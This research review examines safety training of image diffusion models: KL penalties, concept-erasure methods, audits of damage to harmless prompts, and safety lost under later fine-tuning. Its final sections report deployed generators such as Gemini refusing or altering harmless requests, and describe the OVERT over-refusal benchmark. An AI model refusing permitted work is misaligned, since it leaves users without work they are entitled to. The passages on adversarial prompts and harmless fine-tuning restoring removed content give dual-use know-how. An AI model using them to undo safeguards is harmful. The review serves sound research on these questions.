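Kumar and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed below 0.05 throughout training and take this as evidence against drift, but it shows only that each update was small. If 300 updates all shift the mean of a denoising step by the same amount in the same direction, the total shift is 300 times as large, and the KL divergence, which is proportional to the square of the shift, is 90,000 times as large. Updates of 0.0001 nats each would then leave the model 9 nats from where it started. This is an extreme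 case, since real updates don't all point the same way, but the reported figure doesn't rule out a large total change.

SafeDiffusion-R1 provides little evidence about the side effects of a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, because the side effects it reports arose in a run that probably had no such penalty.

### What SafeDiffusion-R1 gained and lost

On I2P, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. Detections of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31. GenEval accuracy rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, and the similarity between everyday captions and their pictures was almost unchanged. But FID on those captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28.

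Most of the training prompts were practice for GenEval, so the gain on that test does not show that safety training improves a model. Accuracy on prompts with two objects rose from 39.65% to 61.36%, while counting accuracy fell slightly. A version trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.12% on GenEval, about two points above the original. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the score is evidence against a large loss of the skills GenEval tests.

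Kumar and colleagues attribute the worse FID mainly to training on generated pictures, which differ from the real COCO photographs used for comparison. They regard the score as a sign of distribution shift, not a direct measure of how good the pictures look. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the original model's pictures are also generated and were compared with the same kind of photographs. The 15-point increase therefore reflects a real change in how the model draws harmless subjects. The change may be in style, since the reward came from a model of human preferences, and FID cannot distinguish a new style from lower quality.

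### Rewards and data as causes

Kumar and colleagues also compared several rewards. The unsafe score in the next table is the average output of a nudity detector on nudity prompts. The FID values come from a different test with a baseline of 90.91, so they cannot be compared with the 37.35 and 52.28 above. The "match and avoid" reward encourages pictures that match harmless prompts and discourages pictures that match unsafe ones.

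| Reward | Harmless training prompts | Unsafe score | FID | Image–text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Steered reward | 7,000 | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |
| Match and avoid | 2,000 | 0.700 | 91.84 | 28.41 |
| Match and avoid | 7,000 | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| Avoid only | none | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |

The "avoid only" reward is the similarity to the unsafe prompt multiplied by −1. It is highest when an image resembles the prompt least, and it does not favour images with a recognisable subject. The trained model produced blurred, structureless images for harmless prompts as well. Its images were more damaged than those of the model trained with the steered reward, and it was also less safe.

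The paper gives only one KL weight for its experiments. If all the runs used it, the KL term cannot explain why one run had an FID of 98.52 and another 167.49. The comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, because the "avoid only" run lacked both harmless prompts and a positive reward. It also does not show whether a strong penalty for diverging from the original model would have prevented the collapse.

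A cleaner comparison kept the training prompts fixed and changed only the phrases that define the safety direction. With a larger, more varied set of phrases written by ChatGPT, GenEval accuracy dropped to 10.8%, about a quarter of the original model's. This may be because the new direction placed ordinary prompts on the unsafe side, so the reward pushed their images away from what the prompts described.

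Another version used only the unsafe phrases. It cut detections of exposed body parts to 15, half as many as the main version, but 33.43% of its I2P pictures were inappropriate, compared with 18.07% for the main version. The paper's abstract reports the 15 detections and the 18.07% together, although they come from different versions.

The two versions may differ because of how the phrases are worded. The unsafe phrases mention only sex and nudity. The safe phrases include "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", so they may have steered the main version away from violence too. Kumar and colleagues present the fall in violent pictures as generalisation from nudity prompts, but some of it may come from the safe phrases. It is hard to tell how much, because CLIP models often handle words like "no" badly.

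### Three other ways to protect harmless pictures

*Direct Unlearning Optimization* (DUO; Park et al., 2024) is an early attempt to adapt preference optimisation to removing unwanted concepts. It adds data and regularisation designed for that purpose. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel et al., 2025) compares DUO with its own method and several others on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The first two columns in the next table show how often prompts produced nudity. The I2P column uses 142 I2P prompts, and the attack column uses prompts optimised to recover the removed content. The FID and CLIPScore columns use 10,000 everyday captions. ESD is a 2023 method that pushes the model's noise predictions away from the unwanted concept. AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts.

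| Method | Nudity, I2P | Nudity, attack | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.66% | 100% | 18.92 | 26.38 |
| DUO | 16.90% | 64.40% | 18.93 | 26.36 |
| ESD | 13.30% | 78.81% | 18.84 | 25.86 |
| EraseFlow | 2.80% | 33.89% | 17.93 | 25.67 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.40% | 16.94% | 21.64 | 24.83 |

DUO barely changed CLIPScore or FID for everyday captions, but it left much more nudity than EraseFlow. Strong regularisation toward the original model, a weaker training signal or different data could each produce this pattern, and we can't determine the cause from this comparison. AdvUnlearn was the safest and changed everyday pictures the most. The safer methods tended to lose more CLIPScore, but FID did not follow the same order.

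Ruan and colleagues protected harmless pictures by changing what counts as the better picture in a pair. They scored every picture as

$$R(c,x)-\lambda\,C(x),$$

where $R$ is the preference score PickScore and $C$ is a learned measure of harm. (Here $\lambda$ is the weight on harm, not the reciprocal of the KL weight.) The picture with the higher total became the preferred one. Ordinary DPO training followed, with the original model as the reference.

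Their data contained 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 for harmless ones. They made a safe partner for each harmful picture by editing that picture with a milder prompt, which kept more of the composition than generating a new one would have. They also trained the harm measure to score all harmless pictures nearly equally. Otherwise, when both pictures were safe, a trivial difference in measured harm could have outweighed a real difference in quality.

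Ruan and colleagues then varied the weight on harm.

| Weight on harm, $\lambda$ | Inappropriate pictures, I2P | CLIPScore, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26.04% | 26.54 |
| 0.15 | 22.12% | 26.46 |
| 0.25 | 21.48% | 25.97 |

The first increase in $\lambda$ lowered the share of inappropriate pictures by nearly four percentage points and barely reduced CLIPScore. The second lowered the share by less than one point and reduced CLIPScore six times as much. Once $\lambda$ is high enough, the safer picture is labelled as preferred in nearly every pair, and the quality score no longer affects the labels. This experiment changed the labels but not the KL strength $\beta$, so the trade-off it shows comes from the reward itself.

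With $\lambda=0.15$, ImageReward on ordinary user prompts rose from 0.161 to 0.282, whereas SafetyDPO had lowered it to −0.106. Both methods use DPO with the pretrained model as reference, so having a reference model in the loss does not determine whether harmless pictures get better or worse. The harmless training pairs came from the same collection as these test prompts, which may have helped, but ImageReward also rose on two other prompt sets. Safety worsened for prompts about illegal activity, where the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 10.18% to 19.81%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their data contained too few such examples.

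EraseFlow has neither preference pairs nor a KL penalty. The user chooses an anchor, such as "fully dressed" for nudity, and the original model generates complete denoising paths $x^*_T,\dots,x^*_0$ from it. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives those paths the right probability under the unsafe prompt $c$. The loss is

$$\Big(\log Z+\sum_t\log p_\theta(x^*_{t-1}\mid x^*_t,c)-\log R-\sum_t\log q(x^*_t\mid x^*_{t-1})\Big)^2,$$

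where $Z$ is a learned constant, $R$ is a fixed reward and $q$ is the process that adds noise to a picture. The idea comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward instead of seeking only the highest one.

Kusumba and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero, and the original model already satisfies the same equation for the anchor, the new model's pictures for the unsafe prompt have exactly the same distribution as the original model's pictures for the anchor. In theory, then, they are just as varied. The proof does not cover other prompts. Kumari and colleagues' KL matching has the same target distribution.

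The anchor is the only harmless prompt used in training. The short training time mostly protects the rest of the model, since 20 iterations take about three minutes on one A100 processor. Kusumba and colleagues stop early specifically to prevent drift. On everyday pictures, the trained model had a better FID than the original but a lower CLIPScore.

Kusumba and colleagues also tested whether the models could remove one detail and keep everything else, such as the wings of a Pegasus or the logo on a pair of Nike shoes. They combined how often the detail disappeared and how well the rest of the prompt was preserved into one score. ESD removed the detail in 94% of cases, more often than DUO or EraseFlow, but its combined score was only 59, compared with 71 for DUO and 76 for EraseFlow. ESD's FID on everyday captions was slightly better than the original model's, so FID did not reflect this damage.

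## Audits of image models after safety training

ESD kept a good FID on everyday captions but still damaged images when researchers used it to remove a single detail. Other teams have since checked safety-trained models for further damage that the usual scores miss. They mostly tested the same group of methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022. These methods differ in how they use the original model.

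| Method | What it changes | Tie to KL or to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, SDD | The denoising network, which learns to treat the unwanted concept like an empty prompt | KL matching, written as a squared error |
| AlignGuard | The denoising network, through pairs of safe and unsafe pictures | A loss derived from a KL penalty |
| AdvUnlearn | The text encoder, through training against adversarial prompts | Closeness to the original on a set of ordinary captions |
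| DES, SafeCLIP, SaFeR-CLIP | The text encoder | Closeness of prompt embeddings |
| UCE, RECE | The attention weights that link text to picture, by a direct formula | No explicit KL term |
| MACE | The same weights by formula, then an adapter | No explicit KL term |
| SalUn, Scissorhands, EraseDiff | The denoising network; the first two retrain only its most influential weights | No explicit KL penalty |
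| SLD | Only the sampling process | None |

No audit varied the strength of a KL term while keeping everything else fixed, so the audits give good evidence on whether safety training has side effects but only indirect evidence on whether the KL term causes or prevents them.

### Checking pictures by asking questions

TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering) turns a prompt into questions, which a visual question-answering model answers from the generated image. For "two red apples on a wooden table", the questions might be whether there are apples, how many there are, what colour they are and what the table is made of. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt, so if the image shows three apples, the answer about their number counts as wrong.

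*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* applies this test to eight safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each model generated one image for each of 4,081 harmless prompts, and Qwen-3-32B answered 25,829 questions about them. The last column of the next table shows the share of prompts that still produced nudity, averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts and one set of sexual prompts from I2P. SAGE is the paper's own method and is unrelated to the language-model study of the same name.

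| Model | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |

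DES shows almost no side effects on the usual scores, with a better FID than the original model and a CLIPScore only one point lower, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points, or 6.2%. Chance error on a score from 4,081 prompts is at most about 0.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the overall drop. On questions about food, the score fell from 84.1 to 71.1, a drop of 13.0 points or 15%, which the paper reports as 13.0%. On questions about spatial relations, it fell by only about a point.

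Avoiding nudity does not require a model to get worse at drawing food. SafeCLIP had the largest drop in TIFA score but still produced nudity for 38% of the prompts, so the damage is not simply a tradeoff for safety.

Despite the criticism of CLIPScore, it does reflect the damage, since it ranks the methods in the table almost the same way TIFA does. But a loss of one point out of 26 looks negligible and gives readers little reason to suspect that one question in twenty now gets a wrong answer. CLIPScore also does not show where the damage is. For DES, it stayed near 0.30 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in every category, including food. FID is misleading in both respects, since it ranks DES above the original model.

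AlignGuard is the only audited method whose loss is derived from a KL penalty. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lowered the TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9, and 36.5% of the attack prompts still produced nudity. SAGE lowered the score to 75.7 on the same model, with 12.2% of the prompts producing nudity. AlignGuard's KL-derived loss therefore did not prevent a drop in TIFA score, but the penalty's effect remains unknown without a test of AlignGuard with the penalty removed.

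### Why matching prompts one by one is not enough

DES, SafeCLIP and SaFeR-CLIP leave the denoising network alone and retrain the text encoder, which turns each prompt into a vector called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards safe ones. To protect harmless prompts, most such methods add a loss of the form

$$1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),\,T_0(p_i)\big),$$

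where $T_0$ is the original encoder, $T_\theta$ the new one, and $p_1,\dots,p_B$ are harmless prompts. The loss is zero when every harmless prompt keeps the direction of its old embedding. It measures closeness to the original encoder, but it is not a KL divergence, because it compares vectors and never looks at the pictures that follow from them.

The loss treats each prompt separately, so it does not measure whether prompts keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose the embeddings of "two dogs" and "three dogs" point 10 degrees apart. If training turns each by 5 degrees towards the other, they become identical and the model can no longer distinguish the prompts. Each embedding still has a cosine of 0.996 with its old position, so the loss is only 0.004. Turning both by 5 degrees in the same direction would give the same loss but keep them distinct.

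A KL penalty on the pictures also treats each prompt separately, but it should penalise this error more strongly. If the original model drew three dogs for "three dogs" 90% of the time and the new one only 10% of the time, the KL divergence on that prompt would be at least about 1.8 nats. The protection would still depend on which prompts the penalty covers.

*The Illusion of High Utility* measures the crowding of embeddings by their spread, the average squared distance from their mean:

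$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2 .$$

The embeddings have length one, so expanding the square gives $S=1-\|\bar z\|^2$, where $\|\bar z\|^2$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts. A smaller spread therefore means that the prompt embeddings are more alike on average. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 72%. Under DES, the spread fell most for food prompts, to 68%, and question categories with less remaining spread tended to lose more in TIFA (correlation −0.86).

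A second measure is the fraction of a prompt's nearest neighbours that stay the same. This overlap also tracked the damage closely across DES's categories, but it does not explain the difference between methods. It was 0.52 for DES and 0.50 for AdvUnlearn, although their TIFA scores are 8.5 points apart.

SAGE provides stronger evidence than these correlations because it keeps DES's safety loss and changes only how training protects harmless prompts. It adds two terms. The first, $\max(0,\,S_0-S_\theta)$, penalises the new encoder when its spread $S_\theta$ falls below the original encoder's value $S_0$. The second rewards the new encoder for keeping the same pattern of similarities among each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder.

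| Terms added to DES | TIFA | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| Spread | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| Neighbours | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| Both | 75.4 | 1.2% |

With both terms, the TIFA score was within 0.9 points of the original model's, a gap that chance could explain, and the food score recovered to 83.5. Most of the damage in DES was therefore avoidable at nearly the same level of safety. Recovery was less complete on harder prompts: on 100 prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the original model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0 and DES 44.5.

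Preserving neighbourhoods also carries a risk, because some of the original encoder's structure belongs to the unsafe content. SAGE therefore adds the embedding of "nudity" to the new embeddings before comparing their similarities. Without that step, average nudity rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and from 2.8% to 14.0% on the adversarial set Ring-A-Bell. The increase may be a small-scale case of unsafe output returning because a model stays close to an unsafe reference, but the evidence is weak. When the researchers kept the step and varied the number of neighbours, nudity ranged from 1.1% to 4.1% with no clear pattern, and they chose 15 neighbours because that setting gave the lowest figure.

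### Composition after nudity removal

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained with different methods to avoid nudity. It measures composition with T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts specify colours, shapes, textures, positions, numbers and relations, and leaves out any prompt that mentions nudity.

A further test used prompts very close to the removed concept. ChatGPT-5.2 rewrote 200 I2P prompts to remove the nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man". A question-answering model then scored how well the generated images matched the new prompts.

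| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.321 | 0.273 | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.265 | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.248 | 17.96 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.233 | 18.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | 0.097 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.070 | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.020 | 73.11 |

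AdvUnlearn lost more than a third of its composition score and nearly two thirds of its score on rewritten prompts, while its FID rose by only 0.61. The scores fell even though its training keeps outputs for ordinary captions close to the original model's, which is the closest any method in the table comes to a penalty on harmless prompts. This protection may have been too weak or covered the wrong prompts, or the adversarial training may have outweighed it.

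Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a trade-off between removal and composition. The methods at the bottom of the table fit that description, but UCE and ACE both removed over 90% of the nudity and kept the original model's composition score. The damage elsewhere therefore comes from particular methods rather than from the goal of removing nudity. UCE's result also depends on how much it has to remove. In the AlignGuard experiments, using UCE to remove 723 concepts left a model that could hardly draw what users asked for.

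ACE appeared harmless on general composition but lost 15% on the rewritten prompts. One version of ResAlign, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning, lost 6% on composition and 41% on the rewritten prompts. Requests for clothed people are among the most common an image model receives, so this damage matters more than its difference from the benchmark average suggests.

The relative losses in some categories look worse than they are because the original model scored low. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that scores for 2D object positions fell by 41% on average, the largest drop of any category. But the original model scored only 0.117 in that category, so the average loss was 0.048. The average shape score fell by 10%, although several methods improved it.

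### Damage to related concepts

The damage near nudity is an example of concept entanglement, in which removing one concept suppresses others that resemble it or often appear with it. To measure this, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark EraseBench in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. It covers over 100 concepts and four kinds of relationship: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same class (goldfish and guppy), and pairs that people usually name together (sun and moon).

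An audit of Stable Diffusion 1.4 removed one concept at a time, then tested each related concept with more than ten prompts and ten pictures per prompt. CLIP classified the pictures. The first column of the table shows how often the model still drew the removed object, and the other columns show how often it correctly drew related concepts.

| Method | Removed object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Pairs |
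|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

ESD uses KL matching, AdvUnlearn keeps the model close to the original on ordinary captions, and MACE has no explicit KL term, but their results on objects similar to the removed one were within about two points of each other. UCE did far less damage to similar objects, but the removed object still appeared in two out of five pictures. Receler, which adds small adapters and trains them against adversarial prompts, did the most harm to other members of the removed concept's class. Accuracy on them fell from 92.1% to 36.7%, averaged over eight removed concepts such as goldfish.

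A classifier can mistake a change of style for a missing concept, so Amara and colleagues also used a question-based score on 6,246 pictures and prompts. For concepts that should have survived, the score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 for UCE, 68.6 for AdvUnlearn and 67.9 for MACE. Eleven people from the researchers' institution also compared 50 pairs of pictures in no fixed order. They generally preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for overall quality and freedom from distortion, but the two models were closer to even on how well the pictures matched their labels. The group was small, but its judgements agree with the automatic scores.

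Amara and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by giving the training a set of concepts to keep. When they removed "cat", including houses, elephants and boats in the set did not help. Adding tigers and panthers helped, although distortions remained, and cats gradually came back as the list of similar animals grew. They showed this with example pictures rather than counts. The result suggests a problem for any method that ties harmless prompts to the original model, including a KL penalty, because protecting the prompts that most need it also does the most to preserve the unwanted concept. A more specific anchor, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, did not consistently improve the results.

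### Subclasses and attributes

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) arranged concepts in a tree, with 11 classes such as vehicles at the top, 79 objects such as cars below them, and the same objects with sizes, colours and materials at the bottom. Each of these three attributes takes one of three values or is left out, which gives $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The team generated four images per prompt with each model and checked them using CLIP and three question-answering models.

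One audit tested UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, of which only ESD uses KL matching. After these methods were used to remove an object, CLIP still detected the object or one of its variants in 23 to 34% of the relevant images. For instance, the prompt "a red bird" still produced a bird even when "a bird" did not.

Accuracy on everything the models should have kept fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for concepts close to the removed one. In one example, removing "blue couch" left all the models unable to draw a blue chair.

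Removing a whole class mostly failed. After training to remove "vehicle", the models still drew vehicles for 92 to 95% of prompts that named a particular kind, such as a car or a bicycle, compared with 96% before training. For kitchen objects, the rate fell further, from 95% to around 60%. A model trained to remove a broad category such as "violence" might likewise miss specific descriptions of it, although the benchmark cannot confirm this because it contains no unsafe content.

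The third test measured how often an attribute was applied to the wrong object. For example, a model from which "couch" has been removed may draw a blue plant when asked for a blue couch and a potted plant. In the original model, the second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures. After training, this happened in 52% for UCE and up to 61% for SPM. Part of the increase may be a side effect of successful removal, since "blue" stays in the prompt with no couch to describe.

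SPM did well in *Erasure or Erosion?*, which removed nudity, but poorly in the audit by Saha and colleagues, which removed everyday objects. Removing one everyday object probably disturbs other everyday objects more than removing nudity does, so the second audit's figures are a poor estimate of how often a model trained to avoid nudity gets a chair wrong. They are more relevant to the harmless prompts closest to the forbidden content.

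### Whether safety survives harmless fine-tuning

Two studies reported in 2024 that ordinary fine-tuning can bring removed concepts back. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to avoid nudity with ESD or SDD, both of which use KL matching. They then fine-tuned the models on pictures of Pokémon, pictures from the cartoon Naruto, or drawings from the website Danbooru. They checked by hand that none of the pictures showed exposed body parts, but chose Danbooru drawings near the border between safe and unsafe. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models generated exposed body parts in response to explicit and suggestive prompts.

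| Safety training | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, adapter | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, adapter detached | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, adapter | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| SDD, adapter detached | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

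In the "detached" rows, Kim and colleagues put the safety training into a LoRA adapter, removed it while they fine-tuned a second adapter on the new pictures, and then attached both to the original model. This prevented most of the nudity from returning, which shows that the new pictures were not simply teaching the model nudity. When the safety adapter stayed in place during fine-tuning, the second adapter seems to have partly learned to cancel it. As a check, they subtracted the second adapter from the original model, and the resulting model drew less nudity even for explicit prompts.

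Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested more methods in *Unstable Unlearning*. In one task they removed 100 celebrities from the model and then fine-tuned it on others. In another they removed hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. The figures show how often the unwanted content appeared before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Celebrities | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
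| ESD | 14% → 95% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 32% → 88% |
| Scissorhands | 8% → 89% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 65% → 67% |

UCE still removed all the celebrities, whereas ESD lost nearly all its effect. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE lasts because its formula maps the name directly onto a broader concept, such as "a person". That mapping suits names better than violence. On unsafe content, UCE's stability means less because it had removed little to begin with. MACE removed more unsafe content than any other method in the table and lost only four points.

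*SPQR* extends the comparison to eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few on newer models. The general test fine-tuned all the weights on about 5,000 everyday pictures with captions. Others used captions in Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi, or artistic and medical pictures. If $\Delta_h$ is the change in the harmfulness score, the benchmark defines robustness as

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}.$$

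An $R$ of 0.5 means no change, a lower value means more harm after fine-tuning, and a higher one means less. The method FMN has an $R$ of 0.149, which by the formula is a rise of only 1.7 points in a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 100. Readers could easily mistake this $R$ for an 85% loss of safety.

Even that conversion is uncertain. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 implies that 0.2% of its pictures were harmful before fine-tuning, but its robustness of 0.726 implies a fall of one percentage point. The two figures cannot both describe the same test, so it is safer to use the values as rankings than as amounts.

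| Method | Everyday pictures | Other languages | Art and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

After fine-tuning on everyday pictures, harm rose for four of the eleven methods and fell for the other seven. With captions in other languages, it rose for six. Harmless fine-tuning therefore does not always weaken safety, and the effect depends considerably on the training data. Kim and colleagues likewise found that harm returned most with the Danbooru drawings.

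ESD's robustness to Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts dropped from 0.684 to 0.020, so a model can look stable on direct requests and still have become easier to attack. The loss of safety does not show in image quality either. In *SPQR*, FID improved after fine-tuning for every method, including those that became less safe.

RECE and UCE were the most durable on everyday pictures, and UCE was also the most durable in *Unstable Unlearning*. Both methods edit attention weights by formula and have no explicit KL term. ESD, which uses KL matching, did much worse than UCE in both studies. These studies compared whole methods, which differ in much more than their use of KL.

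### Does closeness to the original make reversal easier?

Kim and colleagues noticed that nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the pictures took on the new cartoon style. They suggest that the weights first drift back towards the original model and only then learn the new material. If so, a KL penalty might make safety training easier to undo, because it keeps the model close to the original and the weights have less distance to drift back. This is still a hypothesis, since none of the audits compared equally safe models at different distances from the original.

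Their own results do not clearly support it. After fine-tuning with adapters, exposure averaged 29% for SDD and 17% for ESD, although SDD had started slightly lower. SDD might have been expected to move further and last longer, because it removes content more aggressively than ESD. But nobody measured how far either model had moved, and aggressive removal need not mean a larger distance.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simplified linear model. In this model, how much of a removed concept returns depends on the overlap between the directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights and the directions of the concept. Small pushes have large effects where the training data vary little. Distance from the original model does not appear in the result. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable, but their printed bound uses the smallest overlap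 among the fine-tuning directions, so it is zero and does not guarantee any return if even one of those directions has no overlap.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the opposite of the hypothesis when the closeness is on harmless prompts. Fine-tuning minimises the ordinary denoising loss, the squared error in predicting the true noise $\epsilon$. Suppose the original model already makes the best possible prediction $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for the new pictures, namely the average of the true noise given everything the network receives. The error $\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ then averages to zero for any given input, the cross term vanishes, and the loss splits into two parts:

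$$\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2 .$$

The first part does not depend on the new model. The second part is, apart from the weight on each step, the forward KL divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning data. It is also all that fine-tuning could gain by undoing the safety training. If safety training changed nothing on harmless pictures, undoing it would bring no gain, and nothing would systematically push fine-tuning towards it. A KL penalty on harmless prompts should therefore make safety last longer, but a penalty on unsafe prompts gives no such protection and may leave more of the old behaviour easy to recover.

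The assumption is unrealistic for pictures the original model handles badly, such as those in a new cartoon style. Training the model on them changes the shared weights anyway and may accidentally restore the old behaviour.

The more FID improves after fine-tuning, the more damage to harmless pictures there probably was to repair, and by this argument the more safety should be lost. The figures in *SPQR* allow a rough check. Across the eleven methods, the rank correlation between FID improvement and robustness on everyday pictures is about −0.34. The sign agrees with the argument, but with only eleven methods, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. EraseDiff is a clear exception, with by far the largest FID improvement but a robustness above 0.7.

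A direct test would start with equally safe copies of one model, trained with KL penalties of different strengths on harmless or on unsafe prompts. Researchers would then fine-tune every copy on the same harmless pictures and count unsafe outputs at regular intervals.

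## Refusals by deployed image generators

Most people use image generators through a website or an app rather than running the weights themselves. Outsiders can count how often these products refuse requests, but they can't tell from a refusal alone whether a filter or the model's weights caused it. There is good evidence that deployed systems refuse harmless requests, but it does not show that KL-regularised training is the reason.

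### Gemini in February 2024

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, three weeks after adding image generation. The feature used the Imagen 2 model. Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), describes two separate faults.

Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a prompt, such as a request for someone walking a dog, did not specify whom to show. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong, including some about particular historical settings. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

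The first fault caused the system to alter benign requests, and the second caused it to refuse them. The developer's admission is strong evidence that both happened, but Raghavan did not say how often. "Tuning" could mean further training, instructions added to users' prompts, or both. He also did not specify whether the refusals came from the language model that handled the conversation, from Imagen 2 or from a filter.

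### How OVERT chose its prompts

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for counting such refusals. It has 4,600 benign prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories.

The team started from WildGuardMix, which includes harmless questions that language models are likely to refuse. GPT-4o sorted these questions into categories, and Gemini 2.0 Flash turned them into image requests. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his driving record. For violence and discrimination, the existing questions were too mild or too odd to provoke refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts from instructions and examples. One is a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game *Minecraft*.

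Gemini then removed prompts that it classified as harmful. Two team members checked 100 prompts per category by hand and found that at least 92% of those Gemini had labelled benign were benign. After removing near-duplicates, the team gave each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model that handles text and images. They kept prompts that it refused at least a set number of times, ranging from one for privacy and several other categories to eight for illegal activities.

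Because of this selection, OVERT's refusal rates do not estimate how often systems refuse ordinary users' requests. The varying thresholds also make comparisons between categories risky. Comparisons between systems are safer because every system was tested on prompts chosen in the same way.

For the harmful set, Gemini rewrote benign prompts to break the rules. For example, it changed a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger into a photograph of a crime scene with a body. In a manual check of 200 of these prompts, 4.5% were safe.

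### What counted as a refusal

The tests used 200 benign prompts per category, or 100 for the web version of DALL-E 3. Each system signals a refusal differently, so Cheng and colleagues needed several rules:

- For Imagen 3 and the DALL-E 3 API (the version that other software connects to), an error message counted as a refusal.
- For DALL-E 3 on the web, they looked for typical refusal phrases in the written reply.
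- For FLUX1.1 Pro, a completely black picture counted. They had set its safety tolerance to the lowest level, presumably the strictest.
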